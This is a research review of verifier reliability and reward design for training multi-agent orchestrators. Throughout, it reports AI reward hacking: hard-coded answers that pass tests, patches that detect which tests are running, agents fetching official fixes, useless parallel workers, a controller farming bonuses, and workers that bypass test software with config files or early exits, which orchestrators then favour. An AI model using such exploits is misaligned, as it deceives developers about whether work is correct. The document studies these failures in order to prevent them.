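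They also fitted a formula for the loss, meaning how far a run's final true reward fell short of the exact verifier's:

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a training signal

The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the actual loss was 0.204. This agreement is weak evidence for the formula because it was fitted to the same runs.

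The size of the loss did not replicate. Arunkumar and colleagues rebuilt the training code in another framework and varied the model, the numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters. In the first of these runs, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311 under the sufficiency verifier, but the actual loss was 0.084. Across ten such runs, the actual loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. They tested three technical explanations for the difference and ruled them all out. But the sufficiency verifier still did damage in all ten runs, clearly in seven, and optimistic verifiers again did more damage than pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking.

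A test on 14 real access-control policies added little because the task was too easy. Even the exact verifier gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps, and no verifier did measurable damage. The study covered only one kind of task and models of at most 4 billion parameters. Its results support using selection error and the signed gap to choose between verifiers and anticipate the kind of failure, but not to forecast how much correctness a run will lose.

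### Fuzzing the verifier's code

Hand-written results cover only the mistakes their writers thought of. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used a program to produce wrong answers in bulk and ran each through two versions of the same verifier, one with deliberate bugs and a stricter one. Any answer that the buggy version accepts and the stricter one rejects points to a possible exploit. The verifiers checked maths answers, short Python programs and tool calls written in JSON, a structured text format. The bugs were ordinary shortcuts, such as taking the first number in a response as the answer, or accepting a program that prints the expected value instead of returning it.

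The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Ray planted the bugs and designed the wrong answers to exploit them, so these rates don't show how often a typical verifier accepts wrong answers. The effects of individual repairs are more useful. In one sequence of repairs for code, refusing printed output cut the accepted errors from 55 to 26 out of 100, and adding hidden tests removed the rest. For tool calls, checking the arguments' values produced the largest drop, from 374 to 187 accepted errors out of 500. Similar checks matter for an orchestrator whose plans must be readable by a program.

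Exploits were also easy to find without access to the verifier's code. A search that tried answers from a fixed pool and used only the reward as feedback found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials for maths and 98 of 100 for tool calls. A simple learner that adjusted the probability of each answer template reached an average reward of 0.97 on maths, with only 17% of its answers correct. Ray trained no language model, so the experiment is weak evidence of how fast one would find the same exploits during training.

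Ray also fuzzed three existing open-source checkers. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer, and some developers would accept such answers. A checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the test, compared with 90 for math-verify. The third, jsonschema, rejected all 80 bad tool calls because it could not parse any of them. This doesn't show that it would catch a tool call that parses but is wrong, so a fuzzing log should count parsing failures separately from rejections.

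### Gaps in real test suites

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for gaps in tests where nobody had planted any. Language models attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. An attack succeeded if its patch passed the task's tests but behaved differently from the developers' own fix when both ran on the same inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. The paper's first version gave 28.6% because it counted three tasks on which the attacker had submitted the correct fix. Other papers still cite the earlier figure, as 28.5%.

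The rate depends heavily on the attacker. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks on average over three runs, and on 32.0% when the prompt left out an excerpt of the correct fix. A patch that behaves differently from the correct fix isn't necessarily wrong. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt. Some patches were plainly hacks, such as one that checked which functions were running and left the bug in place only inside two of the tests.

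These attackers were told to cheat, which a policy in training usually isn't. Rajan therefore also examined patches that had been accepted as training data because they passed tests. In the set behind one open coding model, 19.4% of 873 patches gave a different answer from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report, and a language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. The share judged wrong was 5.4% in a second set and 2.3% in a third. These shares are rough estimates of how much ordinary training data is hacked. The first two are slightly too high because Rajan left out patches identical to the correct fix. No person checked the labels. When a second model reviewed the first set, the share of wrong patches was 6.4% if both reviews had to agree and 10.5% if either was enough.

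Repairing a test suite can also go wrong. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, but 61.9% of them failed on the correct fix, so training with them would have penalised correct work. In one run, a language-model judge declared seven of eight tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A new test should therefore be added only if it passes on a correct patch and fails on the wrong patch it is meant to block. With both conditions, Rajan's method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the first training set.

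Attacking a grader finds different gaps from testing it on outputs already known to be right or wrong. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan took the correct outputs and spoiled them in known ways, such as by scaling the numbers or replacing them with missing values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and earlier attacks by language models had not exploited any of those five.

The previous section gave the training results from Chuyifei Zhang's study of leaky test suites. The study also included a check that takes little compute and predicts where accepted errors will turn up. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, which has about 105 tests per task. Zhang then compared training on the two sets of tests, using the same 250 tasks, five random seeds and equal computing time for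 both, and registered the main predictions in advance.

Tasks that leaked in the check were largely the ones where training later rewarded programs that failed the larger set. The rank correlation was 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty. The share of these wrongly rewarded programs was 44 percentage points higher on tasks flagged as leaky than on clean tasks. The leaks inflated the reward by 8.4 points but made little difference on new tasks, where the statistical upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points. The check therefore predicts where a test suite will reward wrong programs, but not whether those rewards will harm the policy.

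### Random and systematic errors

Some researchers argue that verifiers don't need to be so accurate. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped verdicts at random, choosing new ones to flip on every pass through the data. According to Zhang's summary, they saw little damage at error rates of up to 15%. Egashira and colleagues, by contrast, made training collapse by planting systematic errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added two kinds of random error to a verifier for school maths problems, rejecting correct answers and accepting incorrect ones. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, rejecting correct answers did more damage.

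These results are mostly compatible, because an error rate doesn't show whether the errors are random or systematic. If the shop's tests accepted a random 15% of wrong patches, each wrong patch would earn 0.15 on average. If the accepted 15% were instead all the patches with a hard-coded date, each of those would earn the full reward.

Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers have persistent biases. Their result is reassuring for a developer whose judge errs inconsistently, but much less so for one with a fixed test suite, whose errors repeat. Persistent errors do not always spread, however, as Zhang's flat error rates show.

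The disagreement over wrong acceptances and wrong rejections has a similar explanation. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend erring on the pessimistic side when a perfect verifier isn't available, which seems to conflict with the finding by Mitsuhashi and colleagues. But a policy can't learn a pattern from random acceptances, whereas it could easily learn the padding that the sufficiency verifier rewarded. Strictness can still hinder learning, because when an orchestrator rarely solves a task, rejecting one of its few correct results removes much of what it could learn from. The graded set should therefore contain several different correct solutions, as patch B shows.

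Tolerance to random noise also depends on the training method. In the experiment with access-control policies, 15% noise per feature altered about 80% of the explanations, and the model ended with a true reward of 0.678. Under an earlier recipe with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of an update, the true reward fell to 0.083 with the same noise. Even with the exact verifier, one run under that recipe fell to 0.401.

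### The pilot and the decision to train

A verifier that ranks results well can still be useless for training if the tasks are too easy or too hard. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, the chance that all eight attempts in a GRPO group get the same verdict is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

This is below 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% at 0.9, 66% at 0.95 and 92% at 0.99. A direct count from a pilot of a few dozen steps is better than the formula because real tasks differ in difficulty.

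Setting limits in advance helps. Before training on the real access-control policies, Arunkumar and colleagues decided to count the run as a test of the verifiers only if, under the exact verifier, the average reward at the first step was below 0.8 and fewer than 60 of the 150 steps had no signal. The first-step average was 0.889 and 85 steps had no signal, so they did not count the run. Other experiments may need different limits.

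The pilot also produces results from the actual policy. High acceptance can mean that the tasks are easy or that the policy already uses a hack, and the developer can tell which only by grading a sample of accepted results. For an orchestrator, the developer should save the workers' patches along with the plans, because a sensible plan can still lead to a patch with a hard-coded date.

No published threshold separates a safe verifier from an unsafe one. Based on the evidence above, a developer should probably delay training if fuzzing or grading finds a trick that works on many tasks, even when the selection error is low, because a small graded set may contain that trick only once. Isolated honest mistakes are less urgent, especially if the run will include audits. An optimistic verifier with a selection error near 0.2 needs repair before training, usually by adding a penalty for whatever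 it ignores. If too many groups have identical rewards, the developer needs different tasks or a finer-grained score. Between two verifiers, the one with the lower selection error is the better choice, or the pessimistic one if their errors are about equal.

### Exploits that appear during training

During training, even a well-tested verifier will receive results that nobody thought to test it on. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in the benchmark of the same name, where an agent uses simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. The verifier checks every action that changes something against a list of correct actions. It requires exact matches for items like message identifiers and uses a language-model judge for free text.

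When Froger and colleagues used this verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user. The agent filled that message with increasingly complex code. One message was mostly nested conditions for finding the user's most frequent contact and never named anyone, but the judge accepted it. The exact checks had not failed. The researchers then had the judge also check the message's style, regardless of the task, and the exploit stopped.

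Froger and colleagues also wrote unit tests for the verifier itself. Each test changes a correct sequence of actions in a way that is known either to keep it correct or to make it wrong, then compares the verifier's verdict with the known answer. Producing graded results this way takes little effort, and developers can rerun the tests after every change to the verifier. Froger and colleagues point out that such tests catch only the behaviour that the test writers anticipate.

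They therefore also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. The verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. A language model that judged each whole attempt at once agreed with the labels only 72% of the time, and 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct. But the 450 attempts came from agents running the benchmark, so the 99% may not hold for a policy that has trained against the verifier for thousands of steps.

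*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes the multi-agent system closest to an orchestrator. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. All of them share one policy and train together, whereas most orchestrators train alone with frozen workers. Zarov and colleagues audited their 147 training environments before the run and every one to three days during it. They had merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories by the end.

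The most common fault, found in sixty environments, was returning some form of the reference solution to the agents, usually in feedback. In one set of coding tasks, every failed submission came back with the names of the hidden tests. A graded set of patches would not have revealed this, because the tests could be sound, so the developer also has to read everything the verifier sends back.

Zarov and colleagues searched the records of each round for signs of cheating, such as commands that read the grader's files. They also looked for large groups of attempts with identical scores, which often meant that a constant answer earned partial credit. For the three highest-scoring attempts in each environment, they rebuilt the submitted work and checked what it did.

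Some repairs left agents another way to get the answer. In one set of coding tasks, agents could find the official fix in the project's version history, so Zarov and colleagues removed it. In 24 of 66 attempts examined in a later audit, agents downloaded the fix or the project's code from GitHub instead. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

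## Setting the orchestrator's reward and dividing credit among agents

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes gives little information about which of the orchestrator's decisions were good. GRPO gives all the text in an accepted attempt the same advantage. In the delivery-bug example, the decision to add a useless reviewer therefore gets as much credit as the instruction that led to the right patch, and the difference in their value shows up only over many attempts.

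As a rough calculation, suppose the tests accept about half of all attempts, and one decision raises that rate by 10 percentage points. Detecting that effect takes about 200 attempts with the decision and 200 without it. The difference is then twice its standard error, roughly the minimum needed to distinguish it from chance. If the decision raises acceptance by only one point, it takes about 20,000 attempts of each kind. Training pools evidence from similar decisions across tasks, so the real numbers are probably lower, but each decision tends to matter less as runs get longer. According to Zhang's survey of orchestrator training, most academic systems train on runs of about 100 decisions or fewer, while the figures for Kimi's Agent Swarm in use are in the thousands.

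Designers therefore add reward terms for particular decisions, such as a bonus for running workers in parallel or a penalty for each call. Zhang found that the larger systems usually combine several terms, with weights chosen by hand. Each term gives the policy more to learn from, but the policy can also learn to score well on that term without doing the task.

### Charges for workers and tokens

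*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives every worker call a small negative reward and gives the task reward only when the orchestrator stops. This trains the orchestrator to decide when to stop, a decision for which Zhang had found no training method as of May 2026. If the penalty for a call is 0.02, another review increases the expected total reward only if it raises the expected task reward by more than 0.02. *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration* (2026) subtracts a penalty for token use from the accuracy reward to discourage pointless exchanges between agents.

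These charges can favour accepted errors, because cheating often takes fewer calls than doing the task. Suppose each call is charged 0.02, a correct patch for the delivery bug takes five calls, and every other attempt takes two. A correct patch then scores 0.90 and an accepted error 0.96. In the earlier group of eight attempts, the advantage of correct patches falls from +1 to +0.94, while that of accepted errors rises from +1 to +1.06.

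The effect is much larger when the tests accept all eight attempts, because cost is then the only difference between them. If four are correct and four are errors that cost less, the correct ones get −1 and the errors get +1. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it suggests that a developer should add cost charges only after closing the gaps in the verifier that let lower-cost errors pass.

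### Kimi's temporary bonuses

Kimi Team had the opposite problem, which they call serial collapse: the orchestrator did everything itself and never learned to use workers. Their reward for Kimi K2.5 adds two bonuses to the task outcome:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the success and quality of the result. The first bonus, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating workers. Zhang describes it as a reward for real speedup, but Kimi Team calls it an "instantiation reward". The second, r_finish, rewards the share of assigned subtasks that workers complete. The bonuses' weights, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training.

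Kimi Team added r_finish because r_parallel alone is easy to exploit. An orchestrator can earn r_parallel by creating many workers without dividing the task usefully. Kimi Team calls this "spurious parallelism" and classifies it as reward hacking. A worker with an impossible subtask won't finish, so r_finish discourages careless division. It does less to discourage trivial subtasks, because the orchestrator could ask ten workers to read one file each and all ten would finish.

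Suppose a success is worth 1 and the bonuses for parallel work total 0.3. An attempt that collects the bonuses but fails the task scores 0.3, while honest serial work that succeeds 20% of the time averages only 0.2, so training favours the useless workers. Once the bonuses are gone, the averages are 0 and 0.2, and training favours serial work. If serial work succeeded 60% of the time, its average of 0.6 would exceed 0.3 even with the bonuses in place. The danger is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where the orchestrator also most needs extra guidance.

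Lowering the bonus weights gradually may not work in an ordinary GRPO run. If all eight attempts in a group fail and four collect a bonus, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the bonus is 0.3 or 0.003, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In such groups, the bonus keeps nearly its full effect until its weight is practically zero. Kimi Team's update subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the effect shrinks with the weight. A developer who copies the bonuses into GRPO should probably switch them off completely while plenty of training remains. However, Zhang warns that removing them abruptly can bring back serial collapse.

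Kimi Team also limit the length of each run in "critical steps". Each stage of a run counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of its slowest worker. If three workers need 4, 6 and 10 steps, running them together takes 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps, while running them one after another takes (1 + 4) + (1 + 6) + (1 + 10) = 23. Kimi Team point out that extra subtasks help under this measure only if they shorten the longest path. However, an extra worker adds nothing to the count if it isn't the slowest in its stage, so a fourth worker that needs three steps leaves the total at 11 whether or not it does anything useful.

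During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. Agent Swarm scored 79.0 on the search benchmark WideSearch, compared with 72.7 for K2.5 as a single agent. Neither result isolates the effect of the bonuses. Zhang notes that Kimi Team have not published the schedule for the weights or enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

A simple check for useless workers in a finished system is to compare how many run at once with how much time this saves over running them in sequence. Gao and colleagues measured both in SwarmBench. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once on average, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. This doesn't show that K2.5's training reward was responsible, because the tasks and how each model divided them also affect the time saved.

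### ParaManager's permanent bonuses

Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, trained ParaManager, a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator that can make up to four calls at once in each of up to 12 rounds. Its reward is the sum of four terms, each between 0 and 1:

- **Task:** 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
- **Format:** the share of rounds in which the output follows the required template.
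- **Diversity:** half a point for a high enough average number of parallel calls, and half for using enough different tools.
- **Efficiency:** the average of a score for text length and a score for tool costs, each of which is 1 up to a target and falls to 0 at twice the target.

The four terms have equal weight, and only the first depends on the answer being right. Yuan and colleagues do not describe a schedule for removing the other three.

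| Attempt | Task | Format | Diversity | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, with parallel calls and low costs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Correct answer, one call at a time, at twice both targets | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The wrong answer can therefore score higher than the correct one if the thresholds for parallel calls and tools are reachable within the cost targets. This need not ruin training, because a bonus that every attempt in a group earns cancels out. Yuan and colleagues also chose problems that a larger model had solved in some but not all of eight attempts, which makes groups with both right and wrong answers more likely. They report that ParaManager outperformed fixed workflows and strong competing orchestrators. But its reinforcement learning lasted only 50 steps and started from a model that had already learned from successful runs, so the policy had little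 time to learn to sacrifice correctness for bonuses.

A designer can reduce the risk by making bonuses depend on success. *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies its orchestrator's efficiency bonus by a factor below 1 when the answer is wrong. If ParaManager's diversity and efficiency terms counted only for correct answers, the wrong answer in the table would score 1 instead of 3. But the orchestrator would get less guidance in training, since it would earn no bonus for trying parallel work on a task it never solves. The condition also relies on the verifier, so a wrong answer that the verifier accepts still earns every bonus.

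### Four failures and their remedies

In a survey, Zhang lists five kinds of reward hacking in multi-agent training: pseudo-parallelism, needless tool calls, padded messages, free-riding, and collusion between a policy and its judge. Zhang writes that published work has reported all of them and directly measured at least two, but doesn't identify which.

The survey calls this behaviour pseudo-parallelism, and Kimi Team call it spurious parallelism. Kimi Team try to prevent it by giving a bonus for finished subtasks, limiting critical steps and removing both bonuses during training. They report the behaviour but not how often it occurred.

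Rewarding an orchestrator for each successful tool call leads to needless calls. The orchestrator can rerun the shop's tests on an unchanged patch and collect reward each time, because the call always succeeds. Two systems in Zhang's survey, MATPO and Agent Lightning, avoid this by making the reward for a call depend on the outcome of the whole task.

A Stanford student project from 2026 measured a closely related failure. Two students trained a controller with about 7,000 parameters to direct a frozen coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in repairing Python programs. The controller took up to 20 steps per program, and at each step it chose one of eight actions, such as editing the code, writing a test, running the tests, asking for a critique or stopping. The students compared three rewards, with five runs each, and evaluated the controllers on 29 problems kept out of the training updates. The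 figures below are trimmed averages over several runs.

| Method | Problems solved | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone, one attempt | 79.3% | 1.0 |
| Controller rewarded only for stopping with passing tests | 73.6% | 4.8 |
| Same reward, minus a charge for tokens and test runs | 78.2% | 3.4 |
| Same reward, plus eight terms for good working habits | 0% | 9.0 |

The eight extra terms were small bonuses for behavior such as running tests after an edit and writing new tests, and small penalties for behavior such as repeating an action. Test runs made up 31% of actions for the controller trained with these terms, compared with 8% for the controller penalized for tokens and test runs. Stops made up 4% of actions rather than 19%, and attempts averaged 14.5 steps rather than 5.2. Four of the five runs reached pass rates of 80–90% early in training and then fell to zero,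 so the controller had learned to do the task and then learned to collect bonuses instead.

The bonus sizes help explain this. A new valid test earned 0.05, plus 0.10 if it caught an existing bug. Ten bug-catching tests would earn 1.5 before penalties, while finishing the task earned 1. The 0.10 bonus was available only while the bug remained. The collapse happened even though the students had already limited the bonus for running tests to the first run after each edit. They did not test the reward terms one at a time, so the main cause is uncertain. The result is good evidence that a policy can learn to collect small bonuses instead of doing the task, but the controller was tiny and trained for only about 4,000 steps per run, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens in large orchestrators.

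Padding messages raises reward only when a judge scores each message. The shop's test suite can't cause this problem because messages aren't part of its input. Zhang reports padding in debate systems but gives no figures. One remedy in the survey, Debate-as-Reward, scores how a debate between agents is resolved and ignores its length.

An agent free-rides when it contributes almost nothing but gets the same shared reward as the others. Frozen workers can't learn to free-ride, but the orchestrator can still keep using a worker that adds nothing, because GRPO credits that choice every time the patch passes.

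In another Stanford student project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park looked for free-riding in teams of three agents that trained together. Replacing one trained agent with the original model changed the team's reward by at most 0.03. Park concluded that there was little free-riding, because no team depended on a single agent. But such a small change could also mean that the replaced agent's training had added very little.

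### Scoring the team with and without an agent

The usual remedy for free-riding is counterfactual credit, which measures how much the team's score changes when one agent is removed. Suppose the shop's tests accept 80% of patches when one worker finds the cause of the bug and another writes the patch. Without the finder, the tests accept 40%, and without the writer they accept none because there is no patch. The finder's credit is therefore 40 percentage points and the writer's is 80. A reviewer whose removal changed nothing would get no credit.

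These credits add up to 1.2, although the team's score is only 0.8. Shapley values solve this by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. The writer adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, for an average of 0.6. The finder adds 0 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, for an average of 0.2, so the two values add up to 0.8. SHARP, a method in Zhang's survey, uses Shapley values to divide credit among a fixed set of agents. Shapley values don't carry over directly to an orchestrator that decides how many workers to create.

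Both methods assume the verifier's score is correct. If the hard-coded date is the only thing the team produces that passes the tests, the worker that wrote it gets full credit. Counterfactual credit can identify which agent was responsible for a high score, but checking whether the score was deserved requires an audit.

For an orchestrator, the comparison has to be between plans. Zhang points out that a successful run can't show whether the orchestrator would also have succeeded without creating a worker. Someone has to run the alternative or estimate its result. After the orchestrator writes a plan, Chen and colleagues' method changes one item in it by replacing a worker's specific duty with a generic one, assigning a weaker model, or stopping one worker from seeing another's output. It then runs the changed plan, compares the two rewards, and trains the orchestrator to prefer the better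 version of that item. The rest of the plan gets no credit or blame from the comparison.

Chen and colleagues tested this on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and the maths benchmarks GSM8K and AQuA. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, GRPO alone raised accuracy by 5.9 to 11.8 percentage points. Adding counterfactual credit raised it by a further 0.8 to 1.2 points and cut the workers' token use by 10% to 32%, so the method was mainly useful for reducing waste. The study did not measure reward hacking, and none of its three changes removes a worker entirely, so it leaves part of Zhang's question open. *E³-Orch* takes a broader approach, in which training branches into alternative decisions during a run and compares their performance and cost.

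The main drawback is the number of extra runs. Removing each of 100 workers in turn, in each of eight attempts, would take 800 extra runs for a single task. Chen and colleagues keep this manageable by testing only a sample of the changes and reusing the output of workers that a change doesn't affect. Because workers' replies vary at random, a single comparison can also credit the wrong choice.

In *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Tsang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these runs by training a model to score the orchestration itself. Their method, OrchRM, uses intermediate results from earlier runs to pair a better orchestration with a worse one, without human labels. A Bradley–Terry model then learns a score for each orchestration. The difference between two scores gives the probability that one beats the other; a difference of 1, for example, means about 73%. Tsang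 and colleagues report that training used up to ten times fewer tokens, and that accuracy improved by up to 8% when the scores guided extra computation at the time of use.

As with other learned judges, the orchestrator can learn to write plans that OrchRM overrates. If OrchRM scores a plan before any worker has run, it also can't detect that a sensible instruction led a worker to hard-code a date. It is therefore safer to use OrchRM to choose which plans to run, and to judge the results with the tests and audits.

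### A team trained against a weak judge

Park's experiment tested whether the way credit is divided affects how far a team exploits a flawed judge. Unlike in the usual orchestrator setup, no agent was in charge and all of them learned. Three agents, each based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, solved programming problems in a shared chat that their instructions described as private. The judge, a weaker model with 3 billion parameters, read the chat and the final code and gave a reward between 0 and 1. Park measured correctness separately by running tests that the judge never saw, and did not use the results in training.

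The teams differed only in how they divided the reward. In the first arrangement, every agent received the full team reward. In the second, each agent received counterfactual credit, which is the team's reward minus the reward after replacing only that agent's contribution with a new sample. In the third, the judge graded each agent separately. Park trained five runs of each arrangement for 240 steps, along with a single agent for comparison, and evaluated them on 50 new problems.

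| Training | Judge's reward | Share passing the tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Team, separate grades | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The gap is smaller with counterfactual credit than with a shared reward. This difference is fairly clear, at about two and a half standard errors, while the improvement in correctness is less certain, at about one and a half. Between steps 120 and 240, the teams kept improving on the training problems, but the share of new problems they solved did not rise under any arrangement.

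The judge was easy to mislead because nearly all its errors were scores that were too high. It gave a reward of at least 0.5 to failing code on 40.5% of problems, and less than 0.5 to correct code on only 1.3%. One program counted how often a piece of text appeared but missed overlapping matches, and still got 0.8. In another case, the judge praised the team's discussion and peer review, although the code failed every test.

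Park attributes the result to counterfactual credit tying each agent's reward to its real effect. This is plausible, because any undeserved reward the team would still get with one agent's contribution replaced cancels out in the subtraction. But an agent that makes bad code look convincing also has a real effect on the judge's score, and would get credit for it. Counterfactual credit may also have pushed the agents less strongly towards a high score, which would fit the lower reward from the judge. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it used only one pair of models on one kind of task.

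The result may not carry over to a deterministic verifier. Much of this judge's error was general leniency, which subtraction can remove. The judge gave even failing code an average reward of 0.61. A test suite that rejects most wrong patches but accepts a hard-coded date has no general leniency to subtract. The worker that writes the date changes the score from 0 to 1, and counterfactual credit rewards it for the whole difference.

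## How retries and delegation let wrong answers pass, and how cheating spreads

An orchestrator can get a wrong patch accepted even if no agent tampers with the verifier or sets out to cheat. It can ask workers for many patches, run the tests on each and submit one that passes. If the bug is hard enough, that patch is probably wrong.

### Many attempts at a fixed verifier

Suppose no worker can solve a particular task, and each attempt independently has a 2% chance of producing an accepted error. The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

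1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is 2% with one attempt, about 64% with 50 and about 87% with 100.

Extra attempts do much less harm on tasks where honest success is common. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being an accepted error, and the orchestrator submits the first patch that passes, the hacked share is 0.02 ÷ 0.52, or 3.8%, whether the limit is one attempt or 100.

The danger therefore comes from the hardest tasks. The table shows the result if half the tasks are impossible and half are the easier kind.

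| Attempts allowed | Impossible tasks accepted | All tasks accepted | All tasks correct | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 27% | 25% | 7% |
| 10 | 18% | 59% | 48% | 19% |
| 50 | 64% | 82% | 48% | 41% |
| 100 | 87% | 93% | 48% | 49% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the average reward from 0.59 to 0.93 but adds almost no correct results. On a reward curve, the increase would look like an orchestrator learning to persist with difficult tasks.

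Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real code. They had models write 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, then took the first program that passed the original tests and checked it against a much larger set of tests. The rate of accepted errors rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early and only the hard ones remained. If an accepted error did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. With the same ratio of harm to benefit, the best limit for the mix of tasks in the table is three. The rate of accepted errors rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for Code Llama, so the best limit may differ between workers.

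A pass that comes after many failures is weak evidence of success. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of training data for mathematical reasoning, gives the probability that an accepted answer is wrong as

(1 − α) × ε ÷ ρ

If a verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, an accepted answer has about a 2% chance of being wrong when half of all attempts pass, 18% when one in ten passes, and 100% when only one in 50 passes. The measured share of accepted answers that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts needed to get a pass. A developer who can audit only a few results should probably start with those that took the most attempts.

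Search can find gaps in a verifier without any training. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model alter programs, scores them with a fixed evaluator and builds new versions from some of the better ones. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system sometimes exploited gaps in its evaluators instead of solving the mathematical problem.

### Access to verdicts and independent attempts

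The retry calculation assumes that the orchestrator learns each patch's verdict before it submits. If it has to pick one without being able to tell them apart, the chance of a pass stays at 2% however many patches it collects. Coding workers often have this information because they can run the visible tests. The orchestrator in MAS-Orchestra doesn't, because it gets no partial results.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to behave alike. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a new branch of code. If a model gets a wrong answer accepted almost every time on a few tasks and almost never on the rest, retrying adds little. So 64% and 87% are upper limits for a fixed average of 2% per attempt. An orchestrator can get closer to them by using different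 models or varying its instructions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accounts for correlations between models and between repeated calls to a verifier when dividing computing time between them.

Feedback can raise the chance of a pass above these limits, because workers adjust their code after each failure. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, so any program that passed had broken the specification. On tasks based on SWE-bench, letting models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%.

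Their results also suggest that harder tasks don't always lead to more cheating. Models cheated more often on tasks that had been easier before they were altered, perhaps because the code took less time to understand. The most dangerous tasks are probably those where honest success is rare but a way to cheat is easy to find.

### Cheating through delegation

Suppose one worker produces correct patches 40% of the time and wrong patches that the verifier accepts 5% of the time, while another produces correct patches 30% of the time and accepted wrong ones 25% of the time. The second worker passes 55% of the time, compared with 45% for the first, so training would favour an orchestrator that chooses the second.

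The same applies to the decision to stop. On the impossible task, each further attempt adds 0.02 to the expected reward as long as nothing has passed. If the penalty for each call is 0.01, the orchestrator maximizes its expected reward by continuing until it reaches its limit. A penalty of 0.03 would make stopping the better choice, but it would also make the orchestrator abandon tasks that honest work has less than a 3% chance of solving per attempt.

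These conclusions follow from how the update works. No published study appears to have trained an orchestrator on verdicts and measured whether it learns such preferences. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, but it trained only the workers to cheat and left the orchestrators untrained.

They first gave two open models documents about how the test software works, then trained them with GRPO until the models bypassed it. The model based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a configuration file that made failing tests show as passed. The one based on Gemma 3 12B mostly ended the program before the software recorded a failure. An orchestrator then assigned each new task to one of four models, one that cheated and three that were clean. It could see the models' earlier code, pass rates, sizes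 and costs, and was told to get tasks solved correctly at low cost.

Several orchestrators chose the cheating model more often than they chose an honest version with the same label, size and cost. Several still did when Hu and colleagues removed the size and cost information. An orchestrator can therefore send more work to a cheating worker without writing a cheat itself. Training on the same verdicts would presumably strengthen that preference.

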